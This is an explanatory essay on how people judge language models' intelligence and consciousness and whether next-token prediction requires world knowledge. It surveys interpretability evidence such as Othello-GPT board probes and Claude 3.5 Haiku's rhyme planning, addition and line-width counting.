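Survey respondents give an overall judgment of language models rather than predict how a model will do on one question. In January 2025, Elon University surveyed 500 American adults who used language models, with a margin of error of about five points. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) reports that 49% thought the models they used were smarter than themselves, including 26% who said "a lot smarter". Another 18% thought the models were about as smart as themselves, 20% thought they were less smart, and 14%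 didn't know.

Users were less sure that models reason. When asked whether the model they used most acts as if it can think and reason, 14% said it does so much of the time, 25% some of the time, 31% at least a small amount of the time, and 18% not at all. Since 49% thought models were smarter than they were, and 39% saw reasoning at least some of the time, at least a tenth of users must have thought a model was smarter than them without often seeing it reason. They may have meant that it knows more, which would fit the picture of a chatbot as a database or library that someone could consult for facts without thinking it reasons.

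The survey asked what the model "acts like", and a person could answer yes without believing that it really reasons, so the results don't show how many users believe it does. Among users who regularly had spoken conversations with a model, 79% saw at least a little thinking and reasoning in it, compared with 51% of those who never had them. Hearing a voice may encourage this view, or people who already see the model that way may enjoy talking to it more.

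Seventy percent of users were satisfied with the accuracy of their model, and 57% said it seems to act confidently. But 23% said they had made a significant mistake or a bad decision because they relied on wrong information from a model. More than half of that group said this had not happened very often.

### What people believe about consciousness

Believing that a model is intelligent is different from believing that it feels anything. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) asked Americans whether AI could have subjective experiences such as feelings and sensations. About two-thirds thought there was at least some possibility that ChatGPT had them. The University of Waterloo publicised the study with the phrase "most people say yes".

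*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) reports how conscious about 410 people rated ChatGPT on a scale that went up to 100. A majority rated it above the minimum, but the median was only 6, so the belief is weaker than that majority suggests. A small number of high ratings raised the average to 21.5. The share who said ChatGPT had no consciousness at all was 43%, up from 33% in data collected thirteen months earlier. This rise may not reflect a change in public opinion, because participants in the later study also had to decide whether to take ChatGPT's advice.

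*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports similar doubt in a May 2024 survey, in which 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers estimated the probability that some AI system already had subjective experience. The median answer was 5% for the public and 1% for the researchers. The medians for 2034 were higher, at 30% for the public and 25% for the researchers.

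People who think a chatbot is conscious don't seem to think so because it is capable. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which displays of self-reflection and emotion did more than apparent knowledge to make a chatbot seem conscious, although the same cues had the opposite effect on some respondents. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming found that people who thought ChatGPT was conscious were no more willing to take its advice, with a very weak negative correlation (−0.10). Colombatto and colleagues treat judgements about experience as distinct from judgements about intelligence.

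People's beliefs about whether an AI has experiences can affect their beliefs about what it can do. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. The survey found no task for which a majority of AI researchers thought so. So someone who is confident that a chatbot feels nothing may conclude that it can't write a good novel, without having read anything it has written.

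### How uneven ability misleads people

By late 2026, the best models could do a good deal of professional work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a score of 41.3% for that model and scores between 17.9% and 21.3% for three other recent models.

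The best models also still fail some questions that most adults would find easy. For *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers started with failures that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the 544 questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the exam.

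The questions aren't typical of what people ask, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had failed and required "Shock Value", meaning that a failure would look absurd in such a capable system. This makes the exam a good collection of the mistakes that mislead people. An adult who couldn't count mugs in a picture would be unlikely to complete a freelance design project, so someone who sees a model make this mistake may assume it can't do harder work either. That inference is wrong for current models, which can miscount the mugs and still complete the project, partly because of how developers train them.

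Social media makes this worse. If a model fails three in every hundred such questions and enough people try it, they will post plenty of screenshots of its failures, and those screenshots don't show how often it answers correctly.

Conversely, a few good answers can make a model look more reliable than it is. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, someone who asks it five questions has an 86% chance of seeing no mistakes, and someone who asks 20 has a 54% chance. These figures are only illustrative, because real errors cluster in certain kinds of question, but they show why a short trial can't distinguish a model that is nearly always right from one that is always right. Similarly, a client who receives one excellent project from Claude Fable 5.2 has learned that it can do work of that quality, but it fell short of the professional standard on more than half of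 the projects in the index.

In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, cited by Dreyfuss and Raux, highly trained consultants with access to GPT-4 became less productive when they misjudged whether it could do a task. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), which covers three preregistered studies, concludes that people also overestimate AI's benefits on simple tasks. The tasks included naming an Olympic medalist and finding another word for "enjoy", which most people could do in the time it takes to type the request.

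It is sometimes reasonable to judge a model by a single failure. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, models' accuracy at counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, even as overall scores rose. Before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra, all eight models had got the same 16% of questions wrong in all three attempts. Someone who sees a model miscount objects in a complicated picture would be right to doubt its next count, but the error doesn't show that the model can't write software.

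### Which models people are judging

People may also be judging a weaker model than the best available. In the Elon survey, 80% of users had only free versions, 16% had a subscription that someone else paid for, and 4% paid for their own. The survey also found that 48% of them used a model less often than several times a week.

The difference between versions can be large. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 only on its paid plans, and even paying users may get answers from a less capable model, because Anthropic automatically redirects many questions about biology and cybersecurity. Kelly and colleagues also tested smaller, faster models alongside the leading ones. Among 12 representative models, the share of question groups that a model got right every time ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, though even the weakest could answer nearly all the groups if it had several tries. Two people who ask different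 products the same easy questions could therefore form very different ideas of what "AI" can do.

Old impressions could mislead people in the same way. Someone who tested an agent on freelance work in October 2025 could reasonably have found it useless, but that judgment was out of date a year later. People who mainly ask for recipes or help with emails would have noticed much less change. In Elon University's poll, almost half of American adults said they didn't use language models at all, so their opinions must come from reports, other people or AI they encounter without choosing to.

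Many people may underestimate current models because they know only a free or outdated one, but the evidence is indirect. Elon's pollsters didn't ask users which version they were rating when they judged its intelligence, and Rainie doesn't compare the ratings of free and paying users. The survey also found that half of users thought models were smarter than themselves, at a time when most of them used free versions. Using a weaker model can lead people to expect too little of the best ones, even if they think the weaker model is cleverer than it is.

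## What a system must learn in order to predict text well

Several AI researchers have argued that a system can predict text well only by learning a great deal about the things the text describes, because text is so hard to predict. If they are right, people have reason to expect certain abilities from a model trained to predict text, even before they have seen any of its answers. Someone who hears that a chatbot only predicts the next word might instead expect it to know very little.

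The argument has four premises:

1. Processes in the world produce text. Someone adds up a bill, commits a crime or thinks about a physics problem, and someone writes down the result.
2. The next token often depends on those processes, and not only on which words usually follow one another.
3. A predictor that represents the processes has a lower loss than one that doesn't. To "represent" a process here means to carry information about it and use that information in predicting.
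4. Training favours lower loss.

The conclusion is that a well-trained predictor will tend to represent the processes that produced its text.

### Where the argument comes from

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon used a guessing game to measure how uncertain a reader is about the next letter of a text. Someone who knew only that English text uses 26 letters and a space would have about 4.76 bits of uncertainty per letter. Knowing how often each letter occurs lowers this to 4.03 bits, and knowing which letters tend to follow each pair of letters lowers it to about 3.1. Shannon had no tables for much longer sequences, so he had people guess the letters, since they implicitly have "an enormous knowledge of the statistics of the language."

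A reader correctly guessed 89 of the 129 characters in one passage. Most of the misses came at the start of a word or syllable, where several continuations were still possible. When a reader could see the previous 100 letters, 80 of 100 first guesses were right, and Shannon calculated that the remaining uncertainty was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. The drop from 3.1 bits to about one roughly measures what people know about English beyond short runs of letters, including its words, its grammar and the sort of thing people write.

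A player in Shannon's game guesses the most likely next letter, while a language model estimates a probability for every possible next token. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) warns against treating the two tasks as the same, but language models can still extend Shannon's measurement to longer contexts. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that the models' results for web text were within Shannon's bounds when they had 100 characters of preceding text, and kept improving slowly up to about 10,000 characters. The next word can therefore depend on something several pages back, although in poems the improvement seemed to level off.

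The best-known example of this argument comes from Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist of OpenAI, in a March 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he describes a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters and clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together and is about to name the criminal. To predict the next word, a reader has to work out who did it.

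Sutskever calls text "a projection of the world" and thinks a network can predict it very well only by learning about whatever produced it. Text even contains information about things people see. He says networks that have never been shown a picture still learn that red is more like orange than like blue.

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting text can be harder than writing it. He was answering people who thought that a model trained on human writing could never become more intelligent than the humans who wrote it. He suggests that the internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The person who made the list only had to multiply, but a system that has to predict the primes from the product must factor it, which is much harder. Similarly,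 anyone can make a typing error without effort, but only someone who knew the writer extremely well could predict which error it would be.

Sutskever also disputed the supposed human limit when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put it to him in an interview.

The website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has another example on its page *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* A physics student interviews an experienced professor, who thinks in silence before answering. The transcript contains only the question and the answer. To predict the answer, a system has to predict how the professor will understand the question, what the professor knows, and how they will apply it. The page concludes that if a model can predict a physicist's original answer the first time it appears, the model must be able to reason about physics at least as well as that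 professor.

The mathematician Geordie Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, compares two missing words that take very different knowledge to predict well. One is in the opening of *Philosophy and Fun of Algebra*, a 1909 book by Mary Everest Boole. The passage, about a monkey called Genius, offers few clues, though a reader can make some reasonable guesses. The other is a symbol in a proof from an algebraic geometry textbook. Anyone used to mathematics can see that it probably stands for a point, but only someone who has followed the proof can be nearly certain which point.

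### Adding two numbers

Arithmetic lets us calculate how much a piece of knowledge improves prediction. Suppose some of the training text consists of lines like "37 + 48 =", with two-digit numbers chosen at random, and each answer is a single token. There are 179 possible answers, from 20 to 198. A predictor that gives them equal probability has a loss of log₂ 179, or about 7.5 bits, on each answer. One that has learned that sums near the middle of the range are more common can reduce its average loss to about 7.2 bits. A predictor that adds the numbers has a loss of almost zero.

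A network could answer two-digit sums just as well from a memorised table as by adding. There are 90 two-digit numbers, so the table would need answers for 8,100 possible pairs, and a network with billions of weights has plenty of room for them. Its success on these sums therefore doesn't show whether it has learned to add.

For ten-digit numbers, the table would need about 8 × 10¹⁹ entries. That is more than three million times the number of tokens the K2 Team used to pretrain any of its models, so a model can have seen only a tiny fraction of the possible sums. To predict the rest, it needs a procedure that works on numbers it has never seen. The procedure can differ from the one children learn at school, as long as it gives the same answers.

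In ordinary language, too, a table of word sequences runs out of entries very quickly, even if it draws on the whole internet. When Williamson was writing, a Google search found no page containing the phrase "tickled an echidna", which makes perfectly good sense.

A predictor can also do better than guessing without learning to add. For example, it might use only the tens digits to estimate the size of the answer. In "37 + 48 =", the 3 and the 4 mean that the answer is between 70 and 88. It might also have learned that when the last digits are 7 and 8, the answer ends in 5. Together these rules leave only 75 and 85, and a predictor that gives each a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit. That is more than six bits below the original 7.2, although the predictor can't carry a digit.

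### What perfect prediction requires

The step from single tokens to whole texts relies on the chain rule of probability:

P(token₁, …, tokenₙ) = P(token₁) × P(token₂ | token₁) × … × P(tokenₙ | token₁, …, tokenₙ₋₁)

By the chain rule of probability, a predictor that gives every next token the right probability also gives the right probability to every whole text, whether a letter, a proof or a novel. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, add that for any distribution of texts, some next-token predictor can reproduce it exactly. This includes texts by people who plan several pages ahead. So writing one token at a time doesn't by itself limit what a system can write, but training may still fail to produce the right predictor.

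Even the best possible predictor has some loss, because people aren't fully predictable. As Williamson explains, the lowest possible loss is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows all the true probabilities. A predictor whose probabilities differ from the true ones has a higher average loss, so ignoring information that would have improved its predictions adds bits to its average loss.

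Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use a mathematical theory of prediction to work out what information the best possible predictor must keep. They imagine a source that moves between hidden states and produces a token at each move. The predictor sees only the tokens. It can still hold a belief about the source, meaning a probability for each hidden state, and update it whenever a new token x appears:

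new belief in state j = Σᵢ [old belief in state i × P(x, then state j | state i)] ÷ P(x)

Here P(x) is the probability the predictor gave x before seeing it. The result is called a belief state. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state more generally as a summary of the past that is as good as the full past for predicting everything that follows.

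The simplest source that Shai and colleagues discuss repeats three steps, writing 0, then 1, then a random digit. Someone who starts reading partway through doesn't know which step comes next. If they see 01, they know the next digit will be random. If they see 10, the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases, the next digit has a 50% chance of being 0.

Now suppose the next digit is 0 in both cases. After 010, the following digit must be 0, and after 100, it must be 1. A predictor that had kept only its 50% forecast couldn't tell the two cases apart, so it would do worse on that following digit. Although the loss scores one token at a time, a predictor can only achieve the lowest possible loss if it distinguishes any two pasts that lead to different futures, even when the difference appears much later.

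Shalizi and Crutchfield proved the underlying theorem in 2001. As Shai and colleagues explain, it applies directly to recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a summary forward. Most chatbots use transformers, which can look back over the whole text at every step and so could in principle recover information they hadn't kept in a summary. Shai and colleagues treat the extension to transformers as a hypothesis. They found support for it inside small transformers they trained on sources with three to five hidden states and two or three different tokens.

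This result is weaker than Sutskever's remark, which Shai and colleagues quote, that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". Infinitely many sources can produce exactly the same text. The best possible predictor only has to separate states that lead to different text, so it doesn't need facts about the world that never affect what anyone writes. The theorem also covers only perfect predictors, and no language model is perfect. It can't be used to work out which information a model will keep if it can't keep all of it.

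### How much a skill lowers the loss

In the addition example, every line was a sum, but sums are rare in most text. If one token in a million is the answer to a two-digit sum, learning to add lowers the average loss by only 0.0000075 bits per token.

Solving the crime in a detective novel also reduces the loss very little, even though the last page may be the most important one to a reader. If there are eight equally likely suspects, solving the crime saves 3 bits when the detective names the criminal. In a book of 100,000 tokens, that is an average of 0.00003 bits per token.

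One reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* uses a sentence about Nairobi as an example. People testing a model ask which country Nairobi is the capital of, but pretraining gives predicting the word "capital" after "the" just as much weight as naming the country.

People are bad at predicting ordinary text. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 people played a version of Shannon's game, guessing the next token in text from web pages. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. A model with only 125 million weights did better than every player. The gap was considerably smaller when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens, perhaps because people aren't used to guessing fragments of words, but the models still did better on average.

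Nobody would have expected that small model to check a proof or solve a murder. A system can therefore predict typical text better than people do and still lack the abilities in Sutskever's and Williamson's examples. It can predict much of that text by learning spelling, grammar, common phrases and the usual topics of web pages.

Once a model has learned the easy things, it has fewer ways left to lower its loss, so the pressure to learn harder things may grow. Scheibner and colleagues saw a pattern that fits this in a model they trained. Its predictions from short stretches of text soon stopped improving much, while its predictions from long stretches kept improving slowly.

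Small savings also add up over a large amount of text. If learning to add would save 0.0000075 bits per token, it would save more than 100 million bits over 15 trillion tokens. The rules of addition take far fewer bits than that to write down, so anyone trying to compress the text as much as possible would include them. Sutskever thinks of prediction as compression for this sort of reason. But training adjusts the weights a little at a time and doesn't search for the shortest description, so this is only a reason to think that learning to add would be worthwhile, not that a model will learn to do it.

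Researchers have found that the loss falls in a regular way as models get larger and read more text. Williamson gives the usual formula, in which N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, L∞ is the entropy of the text, and A, B, α and β are constants:

loss = L∞ + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

The formula helps predict how much a larger model will improve on average, but it doesn't show whether the improvement comes from better arithmetic, better physics or a better memory for song lyrics.

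Developers can also make a skill more useful for prediction by changing the training text. If they add enough worked sums that one token in a thousand is an answer, learning to add lowers the average loss a thousand times as much as before. The K2 Team's mixture of mathematics, code and synthetic text shows how much control developers have over this.

Reinforcement learning can then reward a correct answer directly. The professor example comes from a page that also stresses this later training. One reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* called the question of what a pure text predictor could do "academic" by 2024, which seems mostly right about finished chatbots. If a chatbot is good at arithmetic today, its developers may have trained it specifically for that, so its success is poor evidence of what next-token prediction alone would have taught it.

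### Shortcuts

The detective-novel example leaves out ways to predict the name without solving the crime. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (Wagner, Keydar and Abend, 2025) distinguishes readers who rely only on the clues from readers who also use what they know about detective stories. An experienced reader may know what twists an author likes, or notice that, with only a few pages left, the obvious suspect has been under suspicion for too long to be the culprit.

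Both methods can identify the murderer in Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*. He is the narrator, and the clues are all in his own account. A careful reader might find them, while another might suspect him only because Christie likes to surprise people. Both readers would give his name a higher probability and so have a lower loss.

In Wagner and colleagues' theory, the best possible predictor is a "know-it-all reader" who knows everything about how authors construct such stories. This fits the general argument, since novelists are part of the process that produces novels. But it means the argument can be right that a model learns something about the world and still be wrong about what the model learns. For example, a model that has learned how Christie writes may not help at all with a real murder.

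Memory is another shortcut. Sutskever's example inspired *WHODUNIT* (Gupta, 2025), a benchmark in which models name the culprit in out-of-copyright mystery stories. GPT-4o was right 82.7% of the time. But *WORTH Benchmark* (2026) notes that the models read each story in full before answering, so they didn't have to name the culprit before the detective did. Gupta also thinks the models had probably seen the stories and summaries of them during training. Accuracy fell when he swapped the characters' names, which suggests that memory had helped. The benchmark shows something about how models read and remember stories, but it doesn't test Sutskever's claim.

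A model can't have memorized the answer in the professor example, because the answer is new, but it might still reach it by copying the way people reason. Many texts set out an argument step by step, and a model can learn to write similar steps that lead to a correct conclusion. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggests comparing how well a model predicts the outcome of a news story directly with how well it does after writing out a person's reasoning. If writing out the reasoning helps, some of the model's ability comes from having learned to reproduce human reasoning. That ability is useful and may be a large part of what makes models good at their work, but a model could have it without being able to predict what a silent professor is thinking.

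### What training finds

A model may be unable to learn a skill even if that skill would lower its loss. Yudkowsky gives the example of a list of products of large primes, each followed by its factors. He says GPT obviously won't learn to factor these products, so its loss on the list will be high.

The commenter who suggested the news-story test also describes a version of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the other's move in advance, but encrypted. Playing perfectly would require breaking the encryption, so the game is in one sense harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. A program trained on it would presumably win only a third of its games. How hard it is to play perfectly is therefore not evidence of what the program has learned.

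Another reply is that a model's resources are limited. It has a fixed number of weights and can do only so much calculation before each token, so it has to use both where they lower the loss most. These limits can support the argument, because they prevent a model from memorising 8 × 10¹⁹ sums and so favour a general procedure. They can also weaken it, because they can keep a model from learning a rare skill at all.

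In a later discussion of the post, Yudkowsky accepted a narrower reading, that the training task keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability. This is a good answer to the claim that human text sets an upper limit on what models can do, but it doesn't show that a particular model will exceed human ability.

Training can fail even when a good solution is simple. Bachmann and Nagarajan devised a puzzle in which several paths, or arms, lead away from a central point. The model receives a list of all the connections, the starting point in the centre and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write out the path from the start to the goal. Only the first step is difficult, because the model has to choose the right arm. It could do this easily by starting at the goal and working backwards.

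During training, however, the model sees the correct path up to each point it has to predict. After the first step, it can find every later point by following the only connection that leads onward. Once it learns to do this, its loss is low on most of the path, and it no longer learns from the later steps to look ahead to the goal. When it has to solve a new puzzle of the same kind by itself, it can't choose the right first step. Both a transformer and Mamba, a different type of network, failed this way. Training the model to predict several future tokens at once solved the problem in some settings.

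They designed the puzzle to produce this failure, so it isn't evidence that such failures are common in ordinary text. But it is a clear counterexample to the idea that training will always find whatever would lower the loss, so the fourth premise is safer as a claim about what training tends to find.

Two systems can also have the same loss and work differently, so we can't tell from the loss alone how a system makes its predictions. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes networks trained to predict random walks on a grid that had to end at a fixed point after a set number of steps. The best prediction depends only on the walker's position relative to that point and the number of steps left. Transformers first extracted this information and then used it to predict the next step. Recurrent networks also reached the lowest possible loss,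 but they had no separate stage that isolated the information.

According to *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026), the theory of optimal prediction identifies the states that a predictor has to distinguish, but it doesn't predict how a trained model will generalise to sequences it hasn't seen. For example, the table of 8,100 sums matches addition exactly on two-digit numbers but has no entries for three-digit numbers.

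### What "requires" can mean

When people say that predicting text requires knowledge of the world, they could mean any of these claims:

- **Perfect prediction** requires a system to use all the information in the text so far that affects what comes next. This follows from the mathematics, but no language model predicts perfectly.
- **Reliable prediction of a particular kind of text** requires some mechanism that gets that kind of text right. If there are too many cases to memorise, and simple rules give too many wrong answers, the mechanism has to be a procedure that works in general. This is true of ten-digit sums, and it would be true of original answers to physics questions.
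- **A low average loss** requires a good deal of knowledge about language and about what people write. It doesn't require any particular skill that is rarely useful, such as adding or solving murders.

Sutskever's example and the professor example convincingly support the claim about reliable prediction. A model that regularly identified the murderer in new and varied novels before the detective did would have to be doing something equivalent to working out who did it. It would be unreasonable to dismiss that ability because the model expressed it by predicting a name. But a low average loss doesn't show that a model has the ability, since so little of the loss depends on it.

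To find out whether a model relies only on memory and simple rules, someone has to test it on cases where those would fail. This is easy for addition, because anyone can make up two ten-digit numbers that have probably never appeared together. A model that consistently gets such sums right has some way of adding, but researchers have to look inside it to learn how it adds.

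## What researchers have found inside trained models

Anyone who has a model's weights can record every number the model calculates to turn a text into a prediction. At each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. If a model has learned to add, or to keep track of a board game, these lists should contain signs of it. But training doesn't label the numbers, so researchers have to work out what they mean.

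### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers usually start with a probe, a small program they train to guess one property of a text from the model's activations. For a model that predicts chess moves, the probe might guess whether a certain square is empty. The researchers record the activations at many points in many games, train the probe on most of them using the right answers, and test it on the rest. If it does well, the activations contain information about that square.

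Finding information with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. Some of the information may be left over from the input, which is why researchers usually try the same probe on an untrained network with random weights. Even information that a model has learned to calculate may play no part in its predictions. Researchers can test this by changing the information inside the model and checking whether its predictions change.

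In an intervention, researchers change a model's activations so that they represent something else, let the model finish its calculation, and check whether it produces the output that the altered information would lead to. A different output is not enough, because any large disturbance will change the output somehow. It is useful to compare the results with those of random changes of the same size.

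### A board learned from lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The training data consisted only of lists of moves, in which each token stood for one of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. The data did not describe the board, the rules or which squares are next to each other.

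After the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorising games could not have produced this accuracy. When the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with a disc on square C5, a quarter of all possible games, its error rate was still only 0.02%.

The researchers then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong 1.7% of the time. Probes on an untrained network were wrong about 26% of the time, compared with about 47% for always answering "empty", so a probe can do much better than guessing even when the network has learned nothing.

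For the intervention, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's reading changed for a single square. They compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board, and found an average of 2.68 errors per position without the adjustment and 0.12 with it. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, so the predictions can't have come from a similar position memorized in training.

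The successful probes were themselves small neural networks, so they might have worked out part of the board state themselves instead of reading it from the model. Simpler probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that these simpler probes had been trained to identify discs as black or white, while Othello-GPT represents them as belonging to the current player or the opponent. This makes sense because the rules are the same for both colours. Simple probes can read this representation, and simple arithmetic on the activations changes the model's moves.

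The result also holds for other models. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the same Othello games, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found similar representations of the board in all of them. When trained on the full set of random games, every model predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. The error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. Models already trained on ordinary text did no better than those trained from scratch, and often did worse.

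A model can represent a board and still not rely on it when it learns something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained Othello models a little further on small sets of examples whose answers depended only on the board. If two sequences of moves led to the same board, a model that relied on the board should have given the same answer for both. By this measure, a transformer that had learned Othello did no better than an untrained one. When the researchers trained models to reproduce the whole board, the models' incorrect boards often allowed exactly the same next moves as the true ones. They conclude that the models recover "enough of" the board to predict a legal move.

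Their own results suggest that much of what the transformer had learned about the Othello board did carry over. It learned to identify which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the untrained transformer.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Researchers built Othello-GPT to study it, but others have examined a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of the model that was easier to interpret. It used 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to something a person can name, such as a word or a place. They traced how features affected one another as the model responded to a prompt, then tested their explanation by changing the same features in the original model.

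For example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and features for Texas become active before it answers. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a shortcut that leads from Dallas to Austin directly, alongside the two-step route through Texas.

In the best-known example, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". It ended the second line with "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, though one might expect a system that writes one word at a time to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end.

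When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line leading to "habit" instead, and the words in the middle of the line changed too. They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with the added word in 70% of cases. One poem about moonlight, which had rhymed "light" with "night", ended with a meadow's "verdant green" instead. Changing these features had an effect only when the researchers did it at the line break.

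This is planning in a limited sense, because the model represents a word it has not yet written, and that representation influences the words before it. Boris the Brave compared a model to a driver who makes one turn at a time but has a route in mind, and this finding is direct evidence of something like a route. The planning covers only a single line of verse, though, and Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some, or the model may sometimes write without planning ahead.

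In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used simpler techniques that work on many models. They could change the rhyme, or the answer to a question, by altering these models' activations. So this kind of planning isn't unique to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

But next-token training doesn't always produce planning, even where planning would help. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding puzzle, the model never learned to look ahead to the goal, because it could predict nearly every step without doing so. Looking ahead may improve prediction more in a poem, because an early guess at the rhyme helps to predict several of the words before it.

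### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers by a method unlike the one usually taught in school. For 36 + 59, one group of features adds roughly 36 to roughly 60 and estimates an answer near 92. Another group works out the last digit from the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Any ten consecutive numbers include only one that ends in 5, so the rough estimate is enough to identify 95.

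When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues think it learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. A chatbot's description of how it works is therefore poor evidence of what happens inside it.

The model uses the same last-digit fact beyond explicit sums, including in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations when predicting the year a journal published its 36th volume. In one citation, the correct year was 1995. When the researchers swapped the fact about 6 plus 9 for the one about 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998.

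Whether this counts as knowing how to add depends partly on what "knowing" means. Nikankin and colleagues, cited by Vafa and colleagues, describe a language model's arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb, and Claude's two paths could fit that description. Still, the two paths together give the right answer to many sums without a stored answer for each one. The experiments covered only numbers below 100, so they don't show how the model would add ten-digit numbers.

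### Counting characters on a curve

Emails, source code and scanned articles often have a fixed line width. To predict where a line will end, a model has to work out whether the next word still fits. But it receives only a number for each token, which doesn't show how long the token is. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks. They wrapped prose to widths between 15 and 150 characters, and by the third line the model was predicting line breaks in the right places.

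In one example, lines can be at most 50 characters wide. The last line has reached 42 characters, and the next word should be the name of the element with atomic number 13. "Aluminum" won't fit, so the model predicts a line break. If the element is number 50 instead, "tin" fits, and the model writes it.

The model keeps a running count of the characters in the line by adding up the lengths of the tokens. It represents each of the 150 possible counts as a point on a curve that twists through six dimensions. On a straight line, the points would have to be very close together or some would need very large values. The model represents the width of earlier lines on a similar curve.

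The model then uses attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens, to compare the character count with the line width. The heads rotate the curves for the count and the width relative to each other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes the match strongest when the line is nearly full. Several heads do this with different offsets, because a single head would respond about the same to 5 remaining characters as to 17. Finally, the model combines the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to write.

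The researchers confirmed the main steps by intervening in the model. Removing the six dimensions that hold the count made the model's predictions much worse only when the next token was a line break. By replacing the count in the aluminium example, they could change whether the model broke the line. They also found character sequences that disrupt the counting, much as optical illusions disrupt human vision.

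The study also shows how a probe can mislead. A simple probe built on the assumption that the count lay along a straight line could read it almost perfectly, although the model does not store the count that way.

### A taxi model and its street map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on taxi trips in Manhattan. Each trip listed a starting point, a destination and then directions, such as "N" or "SW". The researchers took the start and end points from real taxi records and generated the routes themselves. Some models learned from shortest paths, some from shortest paths on maps with altered street lengths, and others from random walks.

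On new trips, between 96% and 99% of the models' routes were valid, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path model were the shortest possible. A probe also correctly identified the taxi's current intersection in more than 90% of examples.

The researchers argue that legal moves can be very weak evidence. They imagine a version of Connect 4 in which each column holds 1,000 discs and play continues until the board is full. A program that chose columns at random, with no information about the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

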